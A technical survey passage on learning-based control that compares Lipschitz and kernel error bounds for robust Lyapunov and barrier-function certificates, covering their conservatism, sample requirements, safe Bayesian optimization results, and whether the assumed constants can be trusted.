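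If the barrier condition and the actuator limits conflict, the controller can also relax the barrier condition. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* adds slack only to the barrier constraints and enforces the limits on the input's size and rate exactly. Its optimization problem was feasible at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test. Because the slack keeps the problem feasible even at states where no permitted input is safe, this result doesn't show that the chosen inputs satisfied the barrier condition.

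## How much conservatism each bound adds

The robust condition is conservative even when some input satisfies it at every state, because it must also hold for systems other than the real one. The amount of conservatism depends on how far the error bound exceeds the real residual and on how the certificate uses the bound.

### Measuring the cost

A fair baseline for measuring conservatism is what the same V or h would certify with the true dynamics, because a poorly chosen V certifies too little even with an exact model.

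A conservative error bound shrinks the region that a Lyapunov function can certify. For example, the system ẋ = −x + ‖x‖²x in n dimensions has the ball ‖x‖ < 1 as its region of attraction, and V = ‖x‖² certifies the whole ball when the true dynamics are known. If the model is exact but the engineer can guarantee only that the model error e satisfies ‖e‖ ≤ 0.19‖x‖, the robust condition holds only for ‖x‖ < 0.9. The certified share of the true region is then 90% with one state, 81% with two and 53% with six, so percentages from systems of different dimension are hard to compare.

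The conservatism of a barrier function is the part of the true safe set that it fails to certify. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) define the true safe set as the largest invariant set within the state constraints, and start from a barrier function that certifies only part of it. For example, suppose a vehicle is up to 20 meters from a wall, moves at up to 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². For one sixth of these combinations of distance and speed, no controller can stop it in time, so excluding them is not conservative. If the certificate is computed for only 3 m/s² of braking, it also excludes 13% of the combinations from which the real vehicle could stop.

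The margin can also require larger inputs or worsen performance. It has neither effect where the robust filter leaves the ordinary controller's input unchanged, so a wide error bound may be harmless in one task and prohibitive in another. In the scalar control test of Teutsch and colleagues, their narrower tube brought the control cost after 1,000 measurements close to the cost with perfect knowledge of the residual.

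Finally, a certificate may not exist until the error bound is small enough. In the ball example, the bound ‖e‖ ≤ ‖x‖ is too loose to certify anything. Having to collect enough samples to get below such a threshold is itself a drawback.

### Where the cost arises

The most obvious source of conservatism is a bound that is wider than necessary. If the residual never exceeds 0.05 and the bound ε is 0.2, three quarters of the margin protects against errors that never occur.

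The shape of the bound can also add conservatism. If six error components are each at most 0.1 in magnitude, a ball containing all possible errors needs a radius of 0.245. For a gradient along one coordinate axis, the ball's margin is then 2.4 times as large as necessary. A bound that is symmetric around zero is also larger than necessary if the residual has a known sign. For instance, friction missing from a model always opposes the motion. If its magnitude is between 0 and 0.2, adding 0.1 of friction to the model leaves an error of at most 0.1 and halves the margin.

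Using one Lipschitz constant for the whole region adds further conservatism. Suppose the model omits a drag of 0.01v² at speeds up to 30 m/s. The slope of this residual is 0.02v, so a single constant has to be 0.6. With a sample every 1 m/s, the residual is then uncertain by up to 0.3 m/s² between samples at any speed. Near 5 m/s, a local constant of about 0.1 would reduce this to 0.05 m/s². Reducing the uncertainty to 0.05 m/s² everywhere takes 180 sampling intervals with the single constant and about 90 with local ones.

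The last source of conservatism is requiring one certificate for all models, which may not work even if each model has its own. *LBA-CBF* (2026) reduces this conservatism with a safety filter that enforces safety only for models consistent with recent data. The filter ranks a finite set of candidate models by their prediction error over a recent window. A single tolerance then determines whether it uses only the best-fitting model, several of the best, or all of them.

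The scalar barrier example, with safe set x ≤ 1 and γ(h) = 2h, shows the trade-off between conservatism and safety. Suppose the residual is either −0.2 or 0.2, and recent data fit −0.2. A filter that guards against both values stops the state at 0.8, while one that uses only the best-fitting value lets it approach 1. But if the residual switches to 0.2 while the state is at the boundary, and the second filter takes 0.1 time units to detect the switch, the state can overshoot the boundary by 0.036.

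### The midpoint between two samples

The difference between Lipschitz and kernel bounds is easiest to see in the uncertainty each gives for a scalar residual halfway between two noise-free samples. Let the samples be a distance s apart and have the same value c.

If the residual has Lipschitz constant L, it can differ from c by at most Ls/2 at the midpoint between the two samples. A tent-shaped function that rises from one sample at slope L and falls to the other at slope −L reaches this limit, so the bound cannot be smaller.

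For the kernel bound, let the squared exponential kernel be exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two states. This is the other common convention for the length scale, and ℓ = 1 here corresponds to ℓ = √2 in the earlier formula. With ℓ = 1, the kernel value between the midpoint and each sample is exp(−s²/8), and between the two samples it is exp(−s²/2). Putting these into the posterior variance and writing q = exp(−s²/4) gives

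σ = (1 − q)/√(1 + q²),

which is close to 0.18s² for small s. If the residual has RKHS norm at most B, it lies within Bσ of the posterior mean. The table compares half the width of the resulting intervals.

| Spacing s | σ | Kernel bound, B = 5 | Lipschitz bound, L = 1 | Lipschitz bound, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

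Halving the spacing between samples halves the Lipschitz bound but divides the kernel bound by about four. The kernel's function space excludes the tent because it contains only smooth functions, and a smooth function that has to return to the same value at the next sample cannot rise as far between samples as the tent does.

The kernel bound shrinks further if fitting the samples requires part of the allowed norm. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) recovers the classical noise-free formula, which replaces B with √(B² − m²), where m is the smallest norm of any function that passes through the samples. If both samples equal 0, m is 0 and the table's values are exact. If both equal 4 and s = 1, m² is 19.9 and the half-width falls from 0.87 to 0.39. The posterior mean at the midpoint is then 4.39, so the residual there must lie between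 4.00 and 4.79.

### Why a norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant

In the table, the kernel bound with B = 5 is always smaller than the Lipschitz bound with L = 5. This holds in general, because an RKHS norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ.

In an RKHS, the value of a function at x is its inner product with the kernel function k(·, x). The difference between two values is therefore

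e(x) − e(x′) = ⟨e, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩,

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most B‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes this step as folklore. It makes the RKHS norm a Lipschitz constant if the norm ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖ measures the distance between x and x′.

It remains to compare this distance with the ordinary one. For the squared exponential kernel,

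‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′) = 2 − 2exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)) ≤ r²/ℓ²,

where the last step uses 1 − e^(−t) ≤ t. Taking the square root gives |e(x) − e(x′)| ≤ (B/ℓ)r, as claimed. The constant cannot be improved, since the function B(x/ℓ)exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)) has norm B and slope B/ℓ at zero.

The Lipschitz bound with L = B/ℓ allows every residual that the norm bound allows. Given the same samples, the possible values at any state under the norm bound are therefore a subset of those under the Lipschitz bound. Some functions satisfy a Lipschitz bound but no norm bound. For example, |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but it is not in the RKHS because it has a kink at zero.

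The comparison assumes both bounds are as tight as their assumptions allow. If a looser formula gives β = 20 instead of 5, the tube's half-width at s = 1 is 3.5, more than the 2.5 from the Lipschitz constant.

An independently known Lipschitz constant L can also be much smaller than B/ℓ. With B = 5 and ℓ = 1, the norm bound permits slopes up to 5, but the engineer may know from physics that the slope never exceeds L = 1. The Lipschitz bound is then tighter for sample spacings between about 0.57 and 10. At smaller spacings, the kernel bound is tighter because of the kernel's smoothness. Beyond 10, the kernel bound is tighter again because the norm also limits the residual's magnitude to 5.

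If both constants are valid, the residual must lie in both intervals, so the engineer can use both bounds. In the example where both samples equal 4, L = 1 allows values from 3.5 to 4.5 and the kernel bound allows values from 4.00 to 4.79, so the residual must lie between 4.00 and 4.5.

### What noise changes

If each measurement may be off by up to ν = 0.1, the Lipschitz half-width grows by 0.1, because both readings could be wrong in the same direction. At s = 0.25, it becomes 0.225 for L = 1 and 0.725 for L = 5. The kernel half-width is Bσ plus the largest effect of the noise on the posterior mean, which comes to 0.156. This is about 70% of the Lipschitz half-width for L = 1, compared with less than half without noise. When the samples are very close together, both half-widths are about 0.1.

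Reducing conservatism further requires assumptions about the noise. Lahr and colleagues compared their kernel bound with Abbasi-Yadkori's probabilistic kernel bound on random functions with RKHS norm 1 and noise of at most 0.01. Their bound assumes only a limit on the sum of the squared measurement errors, so it covers biased or correlated noise. The probabilistic bound requires independent noise with mean zero. With few measurements, Lahr and colleagues' bound was much narrower. As measurements were added, it stopped improving, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking and became narrower. They warn that this shrinkage is misleading if the noise is biased or correlated.

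### From width to safe states and samples

In the scalar barrier example, the robust filter gives up a strip whose width is the error bound divided by the slope of γ. The slope is 2, so if the midpoint values in the table apply near the safety boundary, the strip is half as wide as each value. With samples 0.5 apart, the width is 0.11 for the kernel bound, 0.125 for L = 1 and 0.625 for L = 5. With samples 0.25 apart, the widths are 0.028, 0.063 and 0.31.

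The same bounds determine how many samples a region requires. Let the region have sides of length 2, and require a half-width of at most 0.1 everywhere. For the Lipschitz bound, it is best to place each sample in the center of a small cube, whose corners are then s√n/2 away. For the kernel bound, place the samples at the corners of the cubes. The kernel is a product over the dimensions, so the variance in the center of a cube, using only its own corners, is

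1 − (1 − σ²)ⁿ,

where σ is the value for two samples in one dimension. For small σ, the standard deviation therefore grows only by a factor of √n. The next table gives the number of noise-free samples on such grids.

| States | Kernel bound, B = 5 | Lipschitz bound, L = 1 | Lipschitz bound, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 81 | 225 | 5,041 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 100 million |
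| 6 | 1.8 million | 240 million | 3.5 trillion |

The kernel numbers are upper limits, because samples outside a cube also reduce the variance inside it. Still, all three columns grow exponentially. With the kernel bound, six states are feasible in a simulator but not for most physical systems. The table also holds B and L fixed, although a residual that depends on six states often needs larger constants than one that depends on a single state.

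### Comparisons on the same system

Long and colleagues compared probabilistic and worst-case filters on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to follow a path among unknown obstacles. They trained a neural network on 40,000 short sequences of motion. They estimated its uncertainty as the standard deviation of 100 predictions, each made with randomly chosen neurons switched off, a technique called dropout. Other networks estimated the distance to the obstacles from noisy laser measurements.

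The probabilistic filter requires each condition to hold with probability p at each state. Cantelli's inequality gives it a margin of √(p/(1 − p)) standard deviations. The worst-case filter uses error bounds of 3.89 standard deviations. The baseline is an ordinary quadratic program without a margin. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 runs, ten in each of ten environments. Path deviation is the Fréchet distance, the greatest separation between the planned and actual paths when both are followed at the best-matching pace. It is averaged over the five environments in which every controller always succeeded.

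| Filter | Standard deviations | Success, laser noise 0.02 | Success, laser noise 0.05 | Path deviation, laser noise 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 65% | 37% | 0.38 |
| p = 0.2 | 0.5 | 92% | 72% | 0.40 |
| p = 0.4 | 0.8 | 97% | 89% | 0.40 |
| p = 0.8 | 2 | 100% | 96% | 0.44 |
| Worst case | 3.89 | 100% | 100% | 0.49 |

Even a small margin prevented most collisions and hardly changed the path. At the lower noise level, going from p = 0.8 to the worst-case filter increased the path deviation by 12% without preventing any more failures. At the higher noise level, the same change raised the number of successful runs from 96 to 100, which could be chance. In one environment, the worst-case filter found no feasible path to the left of a round obstacle and went around the right instead. The worst-case filter added little computing time, taking 12.2 milliseconds per step compared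 with 8.6 for the quadratic program.

Both filters get their uncertainty from the same networks, so this is less of a comparison between probabilistic and worst-case knowledge than it seems. The filters differ mainly in the number of standard deviations they use, and at p = 0.99 the probabilistic filter would use more than the worst-case filter. The worst-case filter also adds up the largest possible effect of each error separately, which makes its margin larger than the true worst case. Most of the failures reflect errors in the estimated obstacles, since the laser noise does not affect the dynamics model.

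Pan and colleagues compared fixed and learned margins in simulation, using representative trajectories to show the differences. A robust barrier function with a fixed margin was safe but conservative. An adaptive controller that updated its residual estimate at every step violated the safety constraint. Their learned barrier was safe and became less conservative as more data was collected. Adding the confidence interval that guarantees safety made it more conservative again, mainly because the interval grows with the Lipschitz constant of the true residual.

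Differences in sample counts can be much larger. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) replicated an earlier Lipschitz-based method on a two-state DC motor. That method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to compute a barrier certificate with 99% confidence. The paper's own method used 1,000 samples and took 0.9 seconds. On a four-state system, the Lipschitz-based method could guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, even with 10¹⁹ samples. However, the two methods do not provide the same guarantee, since only the Lipschitz argument extends the inequality to every state.

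### Learning only the error that matters

*Safe Stabilization with Model Uncertainties* (2023) points out that Gaussian process regression is simpler and requires less computation when it learns ∇V · e and ∇h · e directly instead of every component of the residual. Learning them directly also removes the conservatism caused by the bound's shape. Suppose a system has six states, the errors in their derivatives are independent with equal standard deviations, and the gradient has six equal components. Combining six separate confidence tubes then gives a margin 2.4 times as large as a single tube for ∇V · e with the same β, because the separate tubes allow all six errors to take their worst values at once.

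*Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems with Uncertain Input Effects* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2020) tests a method that learns the error in V̇ from repeated runs of a simulated pendulum and a kinematic bicycle. The resulting trajectories were very similar to those of a controller that used the true dynamics.

The scalar error ∇V · e can be less regular than the model error e. If e is a constant 0.2 and V = x², the scalar error is 0.4x, which has slope 0.4 while e has slope 0. A steep or sharply curved V therefore increases the Lipschitz constant or norm bound that the scalar error requires. A model of the scalar error also applies only to the V or h it was trained for, so changing the certificate requires refitting the model.

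### Collecting data where the margin binds

Uniform coverage spends most samples at states where the condition already holds easily. In the scalar barrier example, a single well-placed sample can remove most of the forfeited strip. Suppose the controller measures the residual without noise at a distance d inside the boundary and corrects the model by this value. At a smaller distance y from the boundary, the remaining error is at most L(d − y). The robust condition lets the state advance until this error equals 2y, so if the corrected model happens to be exact, the state stops at

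y = Ld/(2 + L).

For d = 0.1, the strip is 0.033 wide if L = 1 and 0.071 wide if L = 5. The controller can then measure again at the new stopping point and advance further. Each measurement shrinks the strip to 1/3 of its previous width if L = 1 and to 5/7 if L = 5, and the state never has to enter a region the certificate does not yet cover. With measurement errors of up to ν, the strip stops shrinking at a width of ν/2, unless the engineer can assume the noise averages out.

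*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* proves that, for Gaussian process models, the state stays strictly inside the safe set with high probability as long as the robust filter is strictly feasible. The controller therefore needs new data mainly where the filter is about to become infeasible.

The same idea applies to verification. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) assumes known Lipschitz bounds but no model. Its method samples where the current candidate for V may violate the decrease condition, then uses the new data to improve the candidate. A few thousand samples were enough for systems with two and three states in a small region, but the number grows rapidly with the dimension and the size of the region. According to the paper, extending the method to controller design would probably produce controllers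 that barely satisfy the stability condition, because the search stops as soon as it finds no violation.

The margin can also shrink during a run even if the dynamics model doesn't improve. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, the margin depends on the current distance between the real system and its reference model. As the adaptive controller reduces this distance, the filter becomes less restrictive, while a fixed margin would always have to cover the largest distance.

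### Conditions over several steps

Some conservatism comes from the form of the certificate rather than the error bound. In discrete time, an ordinary barrier certificate can be a function b that is at most 0 on the initial states, is positive on the unsafe states, and never increases from one step to the next. A safe system may violate the last condition for a particular b because b rises briefly before it falls.

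Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, allow such temporary increases. They choose a number of steps k and a permitted increase η, and require that:

- b is at most 0 on the initial states and greater than (k − 1)η on the unsafe states.
- b increases by at most η in one step from any state where b ≤ (k − 1)η.
- b is no larger after k steps than at the start, from any state where b ≤ 0.

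A trajectory that starts with b ≤ 0 therefore has b ≤ 0 again after every k steps. In between, b can increase at most k − 1 times, by at most η each time, so it never exceeds (k − 1)η and the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state.

Wooding and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, assume that the dynamics have the form x_{t+1} = AZ(x_t) and that only the matrix A is unknown. The list of functions Z, called a dictionary, must include every term in the true dynamics. In their main example, with two state variables and six dictionary terms, a trajectory of seven states was enough to determine A. They trained a network with four hidden neurons for b, using k = 2 and η = 0.1. The solver dReal found a counterexample to the first candidate. After they retrained the network with 20 additional points near the counterexample, dReal found no violation.

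The same b fails the ordinary one-step condition near the state (0.639, −2). Only this one function was tested, so the system may still have an ordinary certificate. The paper also reports that the relaxed conditions required fewer rounds of training across various simulations. However, the certificate is sensitive to rounding. With the published two-decimal coefficients, b rises by about 0.005 over two steps from that state, so a user would need the original network weights.

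Samari and colleagues write that k-step certificates can help where conventional ones fail to exist. For a deterministic system, this can be true only when the certificate must come from a chosen class of functions. Suppose the one-step and k-step conditions hold at every state, as in the original definition of these certificates. Let W(x) be the largest value of b at x and at the next k − 1 states of the trajectory. Moving one step ahead removes b(x) from these values and adds the value after k steps, which is no larger than b(x), so W never increases. Then W − (k − 1)η is an ordinary barrier certificate. The k-step condition is still useful because b can be much simpler than W, which applies the dynamics up to k − 1 times.

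The results of Wooding and colleagues also depend on noise-free data and a complete dictionary, which leave no residual and therefore require no robust margin. With a one-step model error of up to ε and a Lipschitz constant L_f for the dynamics, the error after k steps can reach

ε(1 + L_f + … + L_f^(k−1)).

For L_f = 1.1 and k = 10, the margin is about 16ε, while ten separate one-step errors add up to 10ε. A longer horizon gives b more time to fall, but if L_f is greater than 1, the margin grows faster than the number of steps.

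## Whether the bounds can be trusted

The comparison of Lipschitz and kernel bounds assumed that the Lipschitz constant L and the norm bound B were known. An error bound calculated from these constants is valid only if they are large enough, and measurements alone cannot establish that they are.

### Why data can refute a constant but not confirm it

The argument has four steps:

1. Every data set is finite, so it leaves gaps between the samples.
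2. For every gap, there is a function that is zero at all the samples but not in the gap.
3. Adding a multiple of this function to the true residual leaves every measurement unchanged. A large enough multiple raises the residual's Lipschitz constant and its RKHS norm above any chosen value.
4. The same data therefore fit some residuals that satisfy the assumed L or B and others that violate it.

For a Lipschitz constant, the added function can be a narrow tent. Suppose the samples are 0.25 apart and every measured residual is zero. A tent of height 0.1 centred between two samples has a slope of 0.8 on each side, so if L is 0.8, the model can match every sample and still be wrong by 0.1 between them.

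The second step only needs a function that is zero at the samples, so it also works for the squared exponential kernel, whose RKHS contains no such tent and no other nonzero function that is zero everywhere outside the gap. One suitable function is the kernel function centered at a point z in the gap, minus the smallest-norm function that agrees with it at all the samples. Scaled to height H at z, this difference has norm H/σ(z), where σ is the posterior standard deviation without noise. In the earlier comparison, σ at the midpoint was 0.175 for samples 1 apart and 0.011 for samples 0.25 apart, so a hidden error of 0.1 requires a norm of 0.57 at the wider spacing and 9 at the narrower one. Denser samples make a hidden error of a given size less plausible, because only a more irregular residual could produce it, but they never rule it out.

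Data can, however, prove that an assumed constant is too small. If two exact residuals differ by 0.3 at points 0.1 apart, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 3. If each measurement may be off by 0.1, the true difference could be only 0.1, so the data rule out only values of L below 1. The smallest norm of any function that fits the data is also a lower limit on the true norm. Neither lower limit is enough for a certificate, which needs an upper limit.

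Every worst-case bound therefore combines data with an assumption, which may come from physics or from a statistical estimate that depends on further assumptions. Engineers often add a safety factor as well.

### What happens when the assumed norm is too small

In their 2024 study of safe Bayesian optimization, Fiedler and colleagues measured how often Gaussian process tubes fail. Bayesian optimization searches for the maximum of an unknown function using few measurements. The safe version must never try an input where the function is below a given limit. For example, the function might measure how well a controller performs on a real machine, with the controller's gains as the inputs. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a few inputs known to be safe. It then uses the lower edge of the tube and a Lipschitz constant to determine where the function is above the limit, and tries only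 those inputs.

The researchers generated test functions with a known RKHS norm of 10. In one experiment, they used 100 functions on the interval from −2 to 2, drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and set β = 2, a common choice. On average, the tube failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the tube probably failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. Because the measured inputs all lay between 0 and 1, some failures may have occurred far from the data, where a function with norm 10 can reach values near 10 but the tube's half-width is only 2.

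The next table gives the results of the optimization itself, with 10,000 runs for each of 100 functions. The rows with a value of B use Abbasi-Yadkori's formula for β with a permitted failure probability of 1%. Performance is the value at the best input found, on a scale where the safety limit is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Method | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that could not start | Performance |
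|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz constant only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With B set to a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was still below 1%. But the guarantee should hold for every function, and for the worst one it failed in 13% of runs. With the true norm, no violations occurred in a million runs, so the valid formula is conservative. It also prevented 30% of the runs from starting, and doubling B raised this to 68%.

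These percentages do not transfer to certificates. In safe optimization, each input is a complete experiment, and a single value below the limit counts as a failure. A certificate can still hold when the model error exceeds the tube, if the excess error lowers V or raises h, or if it occurs at states the system never visits. However, a controlled system passes through many states, and a safety filter often operates close to the boundary, where an error does the most harm.

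The Gaussian process certificates also depend on β and B, because they use the same tube. They lose their guarantee if B is too small or if the engineer simply sets β = 2, as Berkenkamp's group did in its pendulum experiment.

### Knowledge from physics

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable bound on the RKHS norm from what they know about a system. The 2024 study reviews the known formulas for the norm. Some use the function's exact values at finitely many points, which in practice gives only lower bounds. Others express the norm as a weighted sum or an integral over frequencies. These formulas show what makes the norm large, but the researchers know of no practically relevant case in which someone has used one to calculate a number from realistic knowledge.

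The frequency formula also shows that the correct B can depend mainly on details too small for an engineer to notice, so intuition is of little help in choosing it. For the kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), a component with angular frequency ω enters the norm with a weight proportional to exp(ω²ℓ²/4). A ripple with ωℓ = 6, whose wavelength is about one length scale, has about 8,100 times the weight of a slow trend. Even if the ripple's amplitude is a thousandth of the trend's, its norm is about eight times as large.

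Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit E on the noise. After measuring y at an input x, it treats another input x′ as safe if

y − E − L‖x′ − x‖ ≥ the safety limit.

The Gaussian process only chooses which of the safe inputs to try next. A poor kernel or a wrong β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, and the guarantee has no failure probability. In the table, this method has no violations and the best performance. However, the researchers computed L from the true test function on a fine grid and added 10%. The experiment therefore tests the rule with a correct constant but doesn't show how an engineer would find one. There is also no proof that the method explores as far as it safely could.

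Physics can sometimes supply L. Suppose a pendulum's length is between 0.6 and 0.8 meters and the model uses 0.7. The gravity term in the angular acceleration is (9.81/length) sin θ, so the residual's slope is at most 9.81 × (1/0.6 − 1/0.7), or about 2.3. This bound requires no samples, but it assumes the length is the only source of error. Dry friction reverses direction when the velocity changes sign, so a residual that includes it jumps and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe also suggest deriving L from a detailed simulation, but that bound can likewise be wrong if the simulation omits a source of error.

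### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that estimating a Lipschitz constant is "similarly nontrivial". They are right about estimates from samples alone, since the bump argument applies to both B and the Lipschitz constant. However, the Lipschitz constant is easier to know. For the squared exponential kernel, a valid B gives a valid Lipschitz constant, but not the reverse. Engineers also know some slopes directly, such as the stiffness of a spring.

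Their own approach estimates B by generating random functions that fit the data and computing the norms of those functions. An earlier version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), averages these norms and adds a margin because the number of functions is finite. The result bounds the true norm with a chosen probability if the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable bound was 5.71 with 5 samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few samples.

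The 2025 method ranks the norms instead of averaging them. It assumes that the true function's norm and those of 1,000 random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. A norm that ranks high enough then exceeds the true one with high probability, much as a high-ranking score does in conformal prediction. With the paper's settings, the method can discard about the 78 largest norms and use the next one as B. A neural network also estimates the norm, and the method uses that estimate as B if it is larger. With 99% confidence, the probability that B is at least the true norm is 90% or more.

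This guarantee applies to one round of learning. The paper extends it to all rounds together, keeping the smallest estimate found so far. That estimate is too low if the estimate from any round is too low, so the single-round argument is not enough to prove the extension.

The more basic difficulty is that a real plant is not drawn from the engineer's random function generator. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their setting as essentially Bayesian. In effect, the generator determines how large the bumps between samples usually are. The engineer no longer chooses B but has to choose a range for the random coefficients, and if that range is too small, the estimated norm may be too.

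In a test with 200 functions whose norms ranged from 1 to 10, the method underestimated the norm twice. These functions were also weighted sums of kernel functions with random centers, so the test came close to satisfying the assumption by construction. On six simulated control tasks, the method never violated the safety limit. SafeOpt often violated it when the guessed norm was small, and usually explored too little or stopped early when the guess was large. The method also tuned a controller for a physical inverted pendulum over 30 rounds without a failure. These results are good evidence that estimating the norm works better than guessing it. But a permitted failure probability of 10% is high for a certificate, and that figure depends on the generator.

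Both versions estimate separate norms for smaller regions, because performance can change abruptly near the edge of stability. The 2025 paper gives the example x_{t+1} = ax_t. After 100,000 steps, the state has shrunk almost to zero if a = 0.9999 and has grown 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001, even though the two systems differ by only 0.0002x per step. A controller's performance can therefore change much faster with its parameters than the dynamics change with the state, which is another reason not to transfer violation rates from optimization to certificates.

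### Estimating a plant's Lipschitz constant

Knuth, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, estimate the Lipschitz constant L of the model error with extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of the largest value in a large sample. The method draws many batches of sample pairs, computes the slope of the model error between the points in each pair, and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. If the slopes have a finite upper limit, these maxima may approximately follow a distribution with a finite endpoint. The method fits such a distribution and sets L to its endpoint plus a statistical margin. The planner then keeps the system close enough to the data for the resulting error bound to be useful. Knuth et al. demonstrated the method on learned models of a quadrotor and a robot arm. A later paper by Chou, Ozay and Berenson uses the same kind of estimate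 with a learned tracking controller.

Extreme value theory can extrapolate beyond the steepest observed slope, so the estimate need not be too low. But the extrapolation assumes the observed slopes are representative of the steepest ones. Suppose the residual has a steep bump that fills one millionth of the region, and the method draws 100 batches of 1,000 pairs. The chance that any of these 200,000 points lands in the bump is 18%. If none does, the fitted distribution and any test of its fit are the same as they would be without the bump. The stated confidence level is therefore valid only if the fitted distribution also describes the slopes that the samples missed.

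### Unknown length scales

The choice of kernel raises the same problem as B. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too large, so it assumed a much smoother function than the true one. SafeOpt then violated the safety limit far more often than the permitted 1%. Their figures are inconsistent, because they report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. A length scale five times too small made the algorithm explore less. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference to performance.

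Engineers usually fit the length scale to the same data as the function. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) allow for the error in this fit by computing a confidence region for the kernel's parameters and deriving an error bound that accounts for all the values in that region. This is safer than treating the best-fitting length scale as exact.

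The bound still assumes the function is a draw from a Gaussian process with some length scale of the chosen kernel. For common kernels, such a function is about equally irregular everywhere. If a drone's aerodynamics are smooth in open air but change rapidly near the ground, data from open air lead to a long length scale and a confidence region that is too narrow near the ground.

### Safety factors

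Engineers often multiply the estimated constant by 2 or more. This protects against errors up to that factor, but the data can't rule out a larger one. A factor is easier to justify when the engineer knows where the error comes from. For example, Fiedler and colleagues added 10% to L to account for the spacing of the fine grid on which they evaluated a known function.

Large factors also increase the number of samples needed. Doubling L halves the sample spacing needed for the same error bound, which multiplies the number of samples by 2ⁿ for n states, or 64 for six states. Doubling B multiplies the number of samples by only about 2^(n/2), or 8 for six states, because the kernel bound shrinks faster as the spacing decreases. In safe optimization, a large factor can prevent learning altogether. When Tokmak and colleagues set B to five times the true norm in one example, SafeOpt could not certify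 any input as safe.

### When the data break the assumptions

Even with correct constants, an error bound can fail because the measurements are not what the formula assumes.

Finite differences are a common cause of bias in acceleration measurements, because they give only the average acceleration over an interval. If the acceleration changes at 20 m/s³ and the interval is 0.01 seconds, the average differs from the initial acceleration by 0.1 m/s². This error has the same sign each time the system repeats the motion, so it does not average out, and it violates the zero-mean assumption of the probabilistic Gaussian process bounds. In the earlier example with 189 measurements at one state, a constant error of 0.1 would put the true value outside the narrowest valid tube, whose half-width was 0.05. The bounds for noise of known maximum size remain valid if that maximum includes the finite-difference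 error.

A residual may also depend on something the sensors do not measure. Suppose a motor's friction changes as it warms up, so that at the same position and velocity the residual is 0.1 when the motor is cold and 0.4 when it is hot. No Lipschitz constant in position and velocity allows a difference of 0.3 at zero distance. An engineer can detect this contradiction in data that include both temperatures, but not in data recorded only with a cold motor.

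Plants also change through wear, repairs and new payloads. An engineer can account for this by widening the error bound as samples age. If the residual drifts by at most 0.01 per day, a sample from 30 days ago needs an extra allowance of 0.3. But past data can't confirm this drift limit either, although they can show that it is too low.

A model can fit data gathered under another controller exactly and still have the wrong sign for the effect of the input. Suppose the true system is ẋ = x + u and the recorded controller always applied u = −2x, so every sample satisfies ẋ = −x. The model ẋ = −3x − u fits these samples exactly, but its input coefficient is −1 instead of 1. A new controller based on this model would push the system in the wrong direction. The residual, 4x + 2u, is zero only when u = −2x. More data from the same controller would therefore not reveal the error, but a few different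 inputs would.

*V-OCBF*, the 2025 offline barrier study, addresses part of this problem by learning the barrier only from recorded actions. Such a barrier reflects what the recorded controller did and tends to underestimate the safe set, so the training gives more weight to the safest recorded outcomes. When the system runs, however, the quadratic program can still choose inputs outside the data. *V-OCBF* states that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

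### Why noise on the control input is a weak test

*V-OCBF* also tests robustness by perturbing the control actions and reports that its safety results remain stable. This test is useful for a controller with imperfect actuators, but an error bound on the model is a much stronger claim.

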